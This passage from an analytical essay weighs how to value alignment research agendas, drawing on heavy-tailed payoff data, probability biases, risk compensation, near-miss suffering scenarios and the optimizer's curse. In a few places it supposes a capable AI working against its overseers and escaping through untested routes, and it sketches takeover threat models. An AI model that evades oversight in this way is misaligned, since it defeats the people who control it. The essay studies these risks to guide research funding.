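With Squiggle's default of 1,000 samples, this is 8% for the interval from 1 to 100, 28% for 1 to 1,000 and 159% for 1 to 10,000. Most runs give too low an answer, and an occasional run gives one far too high. Using the formula for the mean avoids the problem. For a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and no ceiling, more samples do not help. Drawing ten times as many makes the typical average about 2.7 times larger, because the biggest draw grows faster than the number of draws.

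The same thing happens to a funder who looks at past projects. If project values follow the lognormal from 1 to 1,000, the top 1% account for 41% of the mean, and there is an 82% chance that a record of 20 projects includes none of them. The funder would probably conclude that such research is worth much less than it is.

### Are research payoffs heavy-tailed?

Inventions provide the best evidence. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. A lognormal distribution gives the top 10% a 48% share if its 90% interval spans a factor of about 60, and a 93% share if the interval spans a factor of about 9,000.

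Patents show a similar pattern. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes that the top 10% of patents held 47% of the total value in Germany, 56% in the UK and 69% in France, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%.

Economists disagree about the shape of the tail. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) surveyed owners of German patents about what their patents were worth, and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the most valuable ones better than a Pareto. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for university royalties, new drugs and high-technology start-ups. But *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) concentrated on the extreme tail and found it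 heavier than a lognormal's. Its estimates of the tail exponent for financial returns are low enough that the mean may not exist.

Citations are easier to count than money. *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2012) covers 418,438 physics papers, and *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) covers many fields in the Scopus database. Both report the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index α, so the table lists their figures minus 1.

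| Data | Source | Tail index α | Finite mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial returns on patents | Silverberg and Verspagen | About 0.7 | No |
| Citations of patents | Silverberg and Verspagen | 3 to 5 | Yes |
| Citations of physics papers | Golosovsky and Solomon | 2.15 | Yes |
| Citations in the 14 fields where a power law is plausible | *Power laws in citation distributions* | 2.24 to 3.69 | Yes |

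Citations are therefore a poor substitute for value. Anyone who uses them to predict how unequal research payoffs will be could miss most of the inequality.

The exponents are also uncertain in the extreme tail, where they matter most. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows that the tail of a lognormal can look like a power law over a long range and then fall below it among the most cited papers. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) likewise finds that a lognormal, or a power law with a bend in it, fits better than a pure power law. Golosovsky and Solomon instead found that papers that passed 1,000 to 1,500 citations pulled even further ahead than a power law would predict. The financial samples can also be small. Two that Scherer and coauthors analysed contain only 98 and 66 new drugs, so one or two products can change the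 fit.

### How far this carries over to alignment

No comparable data exist for alignment research, because nobody has measured how much past agendas reduced the risk from AI. The patent and drug figures also cover only inventions that reached a patent or a market, so they provide little evidence about agenda A's 74% chance of producing nothing, but they suggest how unequal its useful results might be.

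An estimator can check a payoff distribution against Scherer and Harhoff's data. If agenda A produces something useful, the 90% interval for its value runs from about 1.1 to 182 units, a factor of 165, and the top 10% of those outcomes account for about 85% of the average. Both numbers fall within the range the data imply. A ladder for a very uncertain agenda would need a special justification if its best tier were worth only three times its worst useful one.

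The evidence for infinite means applies poorly to alignment research, because a safety method can at most remove the remaining risk, while a profitable invention can keep gaining customers. An estimator who has studied one agenda should also be able to give its value a narrower range than the spread across thousands of patents. However, every major developer could adopt the same alignment method, which would make its value more concentrated than that of most patents. On balance, the data support wide, skewed ranges with a ceiling.

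Heavy-tailed payoffs also affect how to judge a funder's record. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that many failures should not count against a technology programme and that even a large portfolio leaves a lot of risk. For 100 independent projects, each with a lognormal payoff from 1 to 1,000, the standard deviation of the total is still 90% of its mean. With payoffs from 1 to 100, it is 25%. Two equally skilled funders could therefore easily get very different results.

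### Choosing between tiers and a curve

A reasonable rule is to use tiers when outcomes differ in kind and a curve when they differ only in amount. A useful tool, a limited guarantee and a full solution differ in kind, because they require different things to go right and evidence about one may be little help in estimating another. The cost of a safety method and the share of systems it covers differ only in amount, so a curve suits them. If only the chance of success varies smoothly, as with a problem of unknown difficulty, the estimator should keep the tiers and let their probabilities depend on spending.

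The wrong choice can understate an agenda's value, as Agenda A shows. Suppose an estimator keeps the agenda's 74% chance of nothing but replaces the three useful tiers with a single lognormal that has the same 90% interval, from 1.1 to 182 units. The agenda's mean falls from 16.9 to 12.3 units. Full solutions make up about 4% of the useful outcomes, so nearly all of them lie above the top of the interval, and the lognormal gives them too little weight.

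Many estimates will need tiers for the different kinds of outcome and a continuous curve inside any tier whose values span a factor of ten or more. When one of those curves has a heavy tail, the estimator should double the ceiling and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the outcomes near the ceiling should have their own tier, with a description of what would have to happen and a probability that other people can dispute. This check matters most when a funder is comparing many agendas, because the highest estimate is then likely to be one of the most inflated (the optimizer's curse).

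## When is partial success worth little, or less than nothing?

A ladder overvalues an agenda if the values it assigns to the lower tiers are too high. A component-level result may be useless until somebody finishes the other parts, and a partial guarantee may do harm if people rely on it too much. Agenda A leads agenda B by only 2 units, so either problem could reverse their ranking.

### Parts that need each other and parts that replace each other

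Suppose a plan needs three parts to work, and each has a 30% chance of working. The plan's chance of success is 0.3³ = 2.7%. Research that raises one part's chance to 60% doubles the plan's chance, but that adds only 2.7 percentage points. If the other two parts each had a 90% chance, the same research would add 24.3 points.

Economists call parts complements when each is worth more if the others work. Parts are substitutes when any one of them is enough, so each is worth less if another already works.

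| Chance of each of the other two parts | Plan's chance if all three must work | Plan's chance if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% → 5.4% (gain of 2.7 points) | 65.7% → 80.4% (gain of 14.7 points) |
| 90% | 24.3% → 48.6% (gain of 24.3 points) | 99.3% → 99.6% (gain of 0.3 points) |

These figures assume that the parts succeed or fail independently. The gain is the 30-point increase in one part's chance of success, multiplied by the chance that this part decides the outcome. A complement decides the outcome only if both other parts work, and a substitute only if both others fail.

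If the complete plan is worth 1,000 units, the same improvement to a complement is worth 27 units in one case and 243 in the other. The difference comes entirely from other people's progress. The four ingredients of ARC's plan are complements because the plan needs all of them. If three of them had a 30% chance each, raising the fourth from 30% to 60% would add only 0.8 percentage points to the plan's chance of success.

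Valuing each part separately also gives the wrong total. Raising all three complements from 30% to 60% adds 18.9 points, but three separate estimates of 2.7 points add up to only 8.1. A funder who considers complements one at a time could therefore reject every part of a plan that is worth funding as a whole. For substitutes, separate estimates overstate the total, adding up to 44.1 points when the three improvements together add 27.9.

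Most real cases lie between these extremes. Imagine that avoiding an AI takeover takes 100 points, which can come from technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. Ninety points from research and five from each of the others would be enough, and so would a roughly even split. But these sources can only partly substitute for each other, because even a cheap and complete technical solution does nothing until developers adopt it.

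Suppose that deployment decisions and coordination will together supply between 20 and 80 points, with every total equally likely. Raising the research score from 10 to 20 achieves nothing, because the overall total still cannot pass 100. Raising it from 40 to 50 increases the chance of success from 33% to 50%. Raising it from 80 to 90 adds nothing, because 80 was already enough. The same 10-point gain in research can therefore be worthless or very valuable, depending on the starting score.

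Progress in one area can also make another easier. A reliable way to read an AI's intentions might be worth 60 points as research, and it would also make deployment decisions much simpler because developers could see which systems were safe. An estimator who counted only the 60 points would undervalue the method.

### Is the future all-or-nothing?

Some people give the lower tiers little value because they think the future has almost no middle ground. In the simplest version of this view, either people solve alignment before building superintelligent AI and the future is close to ideal, or they fail and everybody dies.

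The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb suits such a world. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom considers this concept most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

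William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call that assumption Dichotomy and argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one. With 0 for the situation without the action and 1 for the situation with it,

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

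The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which it doesn't happen. Under Dichotomy, the second term is always close to zero.

In their main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If an ordinary good future is worth 1, the change is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, yet the world government is still the right choice under Maxipok.

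An alignment method could have the same problem. Suppose it lowered the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 16% but let a small group take permanent control, which made every surviving future 5% worse. The net effect would be 0.04 − 0.84 × 0.05 = −0.002, so even complete technical success would be slightly harmful.

MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy. One, suggested by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was morally right and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.

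Another defence is that value has a low ceiling. A world of a hundred billion happy, free people sounds close to perfect, so most futures without a catastrophe might come near the maximum. But a similar limit on suffering is much harder to believe in, and without one, futures could differ enormously in how bad they are. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes the related point that human survival may not bring utopia, and that futures without humans could contain very different amounts of suffering.

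The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that it would not establish Dichotomy. If different groups controlled different parts of space and only some put their share to the best use, the future could have anything from 0% to 100% of the possible value.

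Some commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, defend Maxipok. One points out that a rule of thumb only has to work often, and suggests the weaker assumption that most permanent changes away from the best outcomes leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Another thinks rival countries could agree to avoid ending the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. A third argues that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

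The weaker assumption is the best of these replies because it could guide most decisions even if some futures had intermediate value. It still requires evidence that harmful permanent changes usually destroy at least 90% of the value.

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, uses a simpler model in which the expected value of the future is S × F. S is the chance of survival, and F is the value of the future if people survive, as a share of the best possible. "Survival" excludes futures in which humans live on but AI has removed nearly everything of value.

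Improving survival could add at most (1 − S)F, and improving the surviving futures could add at most S(1 − F). If S is 80% and F is 10%, these limits are 2% and 72% of the best possible value. If S is 40% and F is 50%, they are 30% and 20%, so survival has more room for improvement. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an introduction to the series, supports a high S with forecasts that put the risk of extinction at about 4% and 1%. But those forecasts leave out takeovers that humans survive, and someone who expects such a takeover should use a much lower S. The factor with more room for improvement is also not necessarily easier to improve.

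*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a short essay about the value of the future, gives more practical reasons to expect a middle ground. Its author expects weaker AI to change the world gradually and make it more resilient before any system could disempower humanity, and thinks AI may become superhuman at mathematics and science but not at everything else. The author also thinks alignment may be fairly easy and trade with AI systems possible, but doubts that humanity will pursue the most ambitious moral goals. The result would be a compromise between many people and groups, much like the present.

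These judgements don't include probabilities, so they cannot settle the question. They do describe a plausible intermediate future in which AI does the tasks people set but wars, animal suffering and moral disagreement continue.

### A two-valued future still leaves room for tiers

Even if the future could have only two values, a ladder could still have many tiers, because the tiers describe what the research achieves, and a partial result can change the probability of the good future.

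Suppose a good future is worth 25,000 units and a bad one is worth nothing. Agenda A's full solution, worth 1,000 units, then corresponds to an increase of 4 percentage points in the chance of a good future. The limited guarantee, at 60 units, corresponds to 0.24 points, and the useful tool, at 5 units, to 0.02 points. Agenda A's total of 14 units corresponds to an average increase of 0.056 points. None of these tiers requires a future that is only partly good.

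An estimator who sets the middle tiers to zero therefore has to believe both that the future is all-or-nothing and that partial results barely change the odds. The second belief is most plausible when a capable AI is working against its overseers. Closing nine of its ten escape routes achieves nothing if the AI is certain to find the tenth. But if nobody knows how capable the AI will be, or whether it will try to escape, closing nine routes makes a good future more likely.

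Partial results can also give researchers more time. A method that controls only the first generation or two of very capable AI would eventually fail, but researchers could use those systems to look for a better method before then.

### How much harm would change agenda A's ranking?

The ladder's formula still works when a tier has a negative payoff, but the order of the tiers by achievement no longer matches their order by value. If v is the average value of agenda A's limited guarantee, the agenda is worth

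0.01 × 1,000 + 0.05v + 0.20 × 5 = 11 + 0.05v

before costs. Agenda B is worth 12, so the two tie when v is 20.

| Value of the limited guarantee | Agenda A before costs | Agenda A after costs of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 |
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| −20 | 10 | −1 |
| −100 | 6 | −5 |

Agenda A therefore falls behind B while the guarantee is still useful, and stops being worth its cost as soon as the guarantee does any harm on average. If the guarantee's value is below −20, even the binary model would overvalue agenda A, because it counts only the 10 units from a full solution and the ladder's total is less than 10.

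Not every limited guarantee has to be harmful for this to happen. If four in five are worth 60 units, the tier's average falls to 20 when the fifth has a value of −140:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−140) = 20

An estimator who pictured only a typical guarantee would miss this.

### False confidence

A narrow guarantee can do harm if people rely on it for things it does not cover. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

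Because guarantees can fail over time, even a small harm from failure can matter. If the 60-unit guarantee has only a 36.8% chance of holding for its full term, and failure does no harm, the tier is worth about 22 units. A loss of just 3.3 units per failure would reduce that to 20, where agenda A ties with B. A loss of about 35 units would reduce it to zero.

People may also respond to better protection by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. For example, training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may make companies more comfortable releasing more capable ones. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore how this could happen after a breakthrough that aligns many but not all AI systems with little loss of performance. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, worrying levels of risk compensation can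 occur without competition, but competition often makes the problem worse.

Suppose companies use AI for 100 critical jobs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.1. If a guarantee halves the risk of each job and companies respond by using AI for 300 such jobs, the expected number rises to 0.15, even though the guarantee works as promised.

The best reply is that more accidents need not make people worse off, since the extra 200 jobs also produce benefits. A company that understood the guarantee and paid for every accident would take on those jobs only if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The guarantee does harm only if the company misjudges the risk or leaves other people to bear it. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thinks that AI companies and their critics disagree mainly about the facts, which would make misjudgement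 the larger problem. The post itself explains the logic of risk compensation without claiming that it applies to any particular field.

That reply is fairly convincing for ordinary accidents, where a company can lose customers or have to pay compensation. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be outsiders and there might be nobody left to pay them. Ammann's remedies address misjudgement. They include tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check whether events still match the world model. An estimator could reasonably value a guarantee more highly if it comes with such a monitor and a plain list of what the guarantee does not cover.

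### Help to misuse and to capabilities

A successful result can also help the wrong people, as Dalrymple warned about ARIA's machine-learning area. Even a well-meant specification could leave out the interests of people who weren't consulted.

Dalrymple's answer was to control access to the results. A diverse board would decide what to publish or release, with the sole mission of ensuring that the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. In its call for applications, ARIA (2025) asked applicants for rigorous governance and security plans as well as research ability.

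Restricting access to a result can give a tier positive value when open release would make it negative. Suppose openly releasing the method behind agenda A's guarantee would prevent 60 units of harm from accidents but cause 80 units of harm from misuse, so the tier would be worth −20. If a board limited the method to vetted users, it might keep half the benefit and prevent 90% of the misuse, which gives 30 − 8 = 22 units. Agenda A would then be worth 12.1 units, just ahead of B. If the board could recognise a harmful result and reliably keep it secret, the tier could not fall far below zero. Leaks and pressure to publish or sell the method make this protection less certain.

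The harm also depends on what would have happened anyway. If there is a 90% chance that another team would soon release the same method, agenda A's research causes only a tenth of the expected effect, and −20 becomes −2. Researchers who use this argument to excuse a risky release should apply the same discount to their expected benefits.

Safety research may also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The gatekeeper in the 2024 thesis was meant to open up business uses where reliability matters, which would make advanced AI more profitable. Suppose a good future is worth 25,000 units, and each month sooner that advanced AI arrives lowers the chance of that future by 0.1 percentage points, or 25 units. A guarantee worth 60 units would then lose all its value if it brought advanced AI forward by 2.4 months. An acceleration of 1.6 months would make agenda A tie with B.

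The counterargument is that some gain in usefulness is necessary, because a safe system protects nobody if people choose a more useful but less safe one. Dalrymple argues that safety does not matter unless the safe system is an acceptable substitute. This justifies making safe AI competitive with existing AI, but it does not show that the resulting acceleration is small. An estimator would have to compare the research with whatever else is driving AI development. A single method might bring advanced AI forward by only a few days when companies are already investing heavily.

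### Near misses

The most extreme argument for a negative tier comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering. He argues that an almost aligned AI could be much worse than one with goals unrelated to human values. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create people or animals for their own sake, but one that valued minds and misunderstood what was good for them might create a vast number that suffered. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) also lists these "near misses" among the AI outcomes that could contain suffering.

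Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to make the world as bad as possible, and a more accurate description makes the result worse. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, and a slight mistake gives those creatures severe mental illness. Tomasik considers this second case somewhat more realistic, and expects it to produce far less suffering per mind because the suffering is accidental.

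In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign made a similar error in an email, typing "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate" to describe a suspicious message. A reply of gibberish would have done no damage, but this one helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

The argument is strongest for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain one-millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering can then prevent at most that one-millionth, while a sign flip would produce the maximum. If the chance of a sign flip exceeds one in a million, the goal does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. People who also value happiness have much more to gain from alignment, so they could accept a higher risk.

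Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, an economic model in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. The risk is highest somewhere between no alignment research, where there is no attempt at alignment to get slightly wrong, and perfect research, where nothing goes wrong.

In a simple model, developers must both describe human values correctly and get an AI to aim at them. Research gives each step the same chance of success, x. The chance of full alignment is then x², and the chance of a near miss is x(1 − x).

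| Chance of each step (x) | Full alignment | Near miss | AI that does not aim at human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% |

If a near miss is as bad as full alignment is good, and unrelated goals are worth zero, the expected value is x² − x(1 − x) = 2x² − x. This is negative whenever x is between 0% and 50%, but it rises once x passes 25%. Someone who began at 30% would be right to continue the research, even though it had done more harm than good so far.

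Tomasik also gives the strongest replies. An AI that roughly shared human values might at least avoid torture, while a paperclip maximiser could simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also create fewer conscious beings than a fully aligned one. Tomasik therefore does not think it obvious that near misses are worse overall. The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering.

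Near misses also have better remedies than doing less alignment research. Error-correcting memory would protect against a random sign flip, and independent teams could check each other's descriptions of human values. In the model above, raising only the second step's chance of success from 50% to 90% cuts the chance of a near miss from 25% to 5% and increases the chance of full alignment from 25% to 45%. Tomasik also recommends more research on how to avoid near misses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists recommending principles for safe AI design as one way to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The Foundational Research Institute argues that avoiding the very worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right.

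The danger is also much greater for agendas that try to teach an AI everything people care about than for agendas that guarantee something specific, such as keeping a reactor below 50°C. Such a guarantee doesn't require the AI to pursue human values, so a mistake is unlikely to lead to a future designed to be terrible.

For those agendas, a near-miss tier could dominate the estimate. If a near miss had a payoff of −25,000 units, equal in size to the payoff of a good future, a 1 in 12,500 chance of causing one would cancel agenda A's lead of 2 units over B. If a near miss were 100 times worse, a 1 in 1.25 million chance would be enough. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to rank the two agendas by it. An estimator can still ask whether agenda A gives an AI goals that would be disastrous if reversed, and which checks would catch the error before anyone used the system.

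## How reliable are graded estimates, and do they change funding decisions?

People tend to give an outcome a higher probability when they see it divided into named parts. An outcome ladder can therefore distort estimates, because listing more kinds of partial success can make it seem more likely.

### Why naming outcomes raises their probability

In one experiment, one group put the chance that a death in the United States had natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. To explain such gaps, *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events, and that "unpacking" a description into specific possibilities makes it seem more likely.

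Expertise doesn't prevent this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" an average total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

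In a second test, 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. When medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages of the two groups added up to 99%. The excess therefore seems to come from lumping the other three outcomes together when judging one. Estimates for the tiers of a ladder could also add up to more than 100% if each tier is judged by itself.

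Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that the layout of a question also affects people's estimates. As Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, people raised their estimate when each of several business schools that might top a ranking had its own branch to fill in, but not when a single question listed the schools together. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They think people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches and then adjust too little.

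In one experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of estimation, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. One group assigned probabilities to five ranges and gave "more than 1,000" a median probability of 12%. The other group saw that range split into four and gave those four ranges 27% in total.

The effect was stronger when people knew less. MBA students estimated the chance that each of two stock indexes would end the year at 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, which they knew almost nothing about, the median estimate was 25% when that range was a single branch and 75% when it was split into three. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%. Someone estimating the chance that a new theory of neural networks will succeed probably has more in common with the students guessing about Jakarta.

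Partition dependence may be weaker than it appeared in older studies. Espinosa's *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (2025) reviews a replication by Ding and Feldman, who repeated four related studies with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most scenarios, but seven of the eleven effects were smaller than in the original and two were indistinguishable from zero.

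Giving ranges instead of single probabilities does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias when people gave a lower and an upper probability. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found that a related bias persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires.

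### What splitting a tier does to agenda A

Agenda A has a 20% chance of ending with a useful tool. Suppose the estimator splits that tier into four kinds of tool (a monitor, a data set, a training method and a test), gives each a 10% chance and still values each at 5 units. The chance of ending with some tool is now 40%, and the chance of ending with nothing falls from 74% to 54%. The agenda's value rises from 14 units to 15, although nobody has learned anything new about the research.

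The damage is much greater in a model that chains probabilities, like the one in Squiggle. An estimator who makes the chain fit the new 40% has to raise the first probability from 26% to 52%. That doubles the probability of every tier and raises agenda A's estimated value to 28 units.

Fox and Clemen's explanation also predicts something less obvious, which is that the pull towards equal probabilities inflates rare outcomes most. Suppose an estimator's answer for each row is 90% real belief and 10% an equal share of the total. If there are n rows and the real belief is p, the answer is

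0.9p + 0.1/n

The table applies this to agenda A, using the original values of 5, 60 and 1,000 units.

| How the estimator lists the outcomes | Rows | Judged chance of a full solution | Value of agenda A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs, with no pull | 4 | 1% | 14 |
| "Full solution" and "anything else" | 2 | 5.9% | 59 |
| The original four tiers | 4 | 3.4% | 39 |
| The tool split into four | 7 | 2.3% | 28 |
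| The "nothing" tier split into five reasons for failure | 8 | 2.2% | 26 |

Splitting the tool still raises the total chance of a tool, from 20.5% to 23.7%. But it lowers the agenda's value, because each row's equal share gets smaller and the full solution loses more than the tools gain. The binary model does worst of all. So the bias is a reason to distrust small probabilities in any format, and no reason to go back to two outcomes. (The 10% pull is invented, and someone who has thought hard about why the chance should be 1% may feel much less of it.)

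### Do people agree about the value of research?

Few people have tested this directly. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who has worked with QURI, ran several experiments as part of the series *Estimating value*. One covered nine grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Six researchers whose judgement Sempere trusted estimated how valuable the grants had turned out to be relative to each other.

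Most participants used two methods. In the first, they compared pairs of grants in an app, which built a scale of values from their answers. In the second, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, a participant's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap.

The researchers then talked for an hour and estimated again. This time their intervals mostly overlapped. On a scale where all nine grants add up to roughly 100, the narrowest of the six intervals for the first grant on the list, which funded AI governance research at Oxford, ran from 48 to 90, and the widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlap, but the widest rules out very little. Another reached down to −16, so that researcher thought the grant might have done harm. Many of the researchers agreed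 that a single grant supplied most of the total value and that several were close to worthless.

Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, since it could come from shared knowledge or from social pressure. Sempere also thinks most of the intervals were too narrow, perhaps because some participants gave a range for a grant's expected value and others gave a range for what it had achieved.

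One commenter argued that the experiment should have asked for single numbers, because distributions made the work slower and more error-prone and readers mostly looked at the middle values anyway. It was also unclear what the ranges described. If a research direction had an 80% chance of being useless, an estimator could either multiply the whole range by 0.2 or put most of the probability near zero.

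Sempere replied that both are legitimate, since the first gives the expected value and the second gives the spread of possible outcomes. Distributions also let people work out which inputs matter and whether more information is worth gathering. That is a good defence of using distributions in a careful model, but the commenter is right about this experiment. A funder needs nine averages to rank nine grants by expected value, and the participants could have stated those directly if they had remembered to include the unlikely large successes.

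A rough calculation that Sempere added for the Oxford group GovAI shows how easily such estimates go wrong. It multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030 by a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the developer, and a 5-point improvement in the odds of a good outcome. Sempere reported a benefit of 0.081 percentage points, then replaced the numbers with ranges and reported 0.52. But the single numbers multiply to 0.16, and the ranges give an average of about 0.05. Using ranges therefore cut the estimate to about a third, because the inputs were more cautious, although the reported figures showed a sixfold increase. Errors by factors of two and ten, in a model with four inputs, are as large as many of the disagreements that such models are meant to settle.

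### Can experts or AI tell good proposals from bad ones?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, which is a simpler judgment than estimating a proposal's value. The correct answers were based on scores from ten paid safety researchers, who assessed 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

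The human results matter most for graded estimates. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. When Baig and colleagues compared each researcher after discussion with the pair who had *not* been in the same conversation, agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had both discussed and rated as strongly confident.

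One reason to discount the agreement in Sempere's experiment is that everyone joined the same discussion or read its notes. People who talk to each other may converge on an answer that another group would reject.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans would match the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it had little time to reason. Some of its errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

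The 77% overstates how well people agree in general, since the benchmark leaves out the close calls. However, a commenter on *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and somebody deciding on a large grant would spend far longer. More time would presumably fix some of the disagreements, such as the roughly 17% that came from misreading the proposal and the 9% that came from not knowing of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. An outcome ladder would at least record these last two kinds of disagreement separately.

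The benchmark cannot show who was right, because it uses agreement with experienced researchers as a stand-in for the value of the research, which nobody will know for years.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors cause a further problem when a funder picks the agenda with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be too high, so the chosen agenda will tend to turn out less valuable than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

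Suppose a set of agendas are all worth exactly 14 units, and the estimates of their value are unbiased but imprecise. The table gives the average of the highest estimate.

| Size of the errors | Highest of 10 estimates | Highest of 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 7 units | 25 | 32 |
| Lognormal, 90% interval spanning a factor of 10 | 35 | 67 |
| Lognormal, 90% interval spanning a factor of 100 | 66 | about 220 |

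Estimates of heavy-tailed payoffs usually look like the lower rows, because they multiply several uncertain numbers and the errors multiply too. In that case, a funder who compared 100 agendas would expect about 220 units from the one with the highest estimate and get 14. The shortfall grows as the funder compares more agendas, and it grows much faster with lognormal errors than with normally distributed ones.

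The standard correction is to move each estimate towards the average for comparable projects. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves,

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

An estimate with small errors has a w close to 1 and barely changes, while a very speculative one moves most of the way to the average.

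This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose comparable agendas are worth 10 units on average. Agenda A is estimated at 14 units, but that estimate depends on a long list of guesses, so its w is 0.3. Agenda B's estimate of 12 units rests on better evidence and has a w of 0.8. The corrected values are 11.2 for A and 11.6 for B.

For a heavy-tailed payoff, the estimator can apply the same formula to the logarithms. Suppose the typical agenda is worth 5 units, and the true values and the errors each have a 90% interval spanning a factor of 100, so w is 0.5. An agenda estimated at 500 units then has a corrected median of √(5 × 500) = 50 and a corrected mean of about 82, less than a fifth of the original estimate.

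Nobody has the data to set w or the average for alignment agendas. Anyone making an estimate has to guess them, so the correction is less scientific than it looks. But leaving it out assumes that w is 1, which is the least believable value given the experiments on agreement.

### When a ladder changes the ranking

If the estimates are this unreliable, many details of a ladder cannot affect a sensible funder's decisions. With equal costs, the ladder reverses a binary ranking only when one agenda's advantage in partial results is larger than the other's advantage in full success. For agendas A and B, the advantage in partial results is 4 units and the advantage in full success is 2 units.

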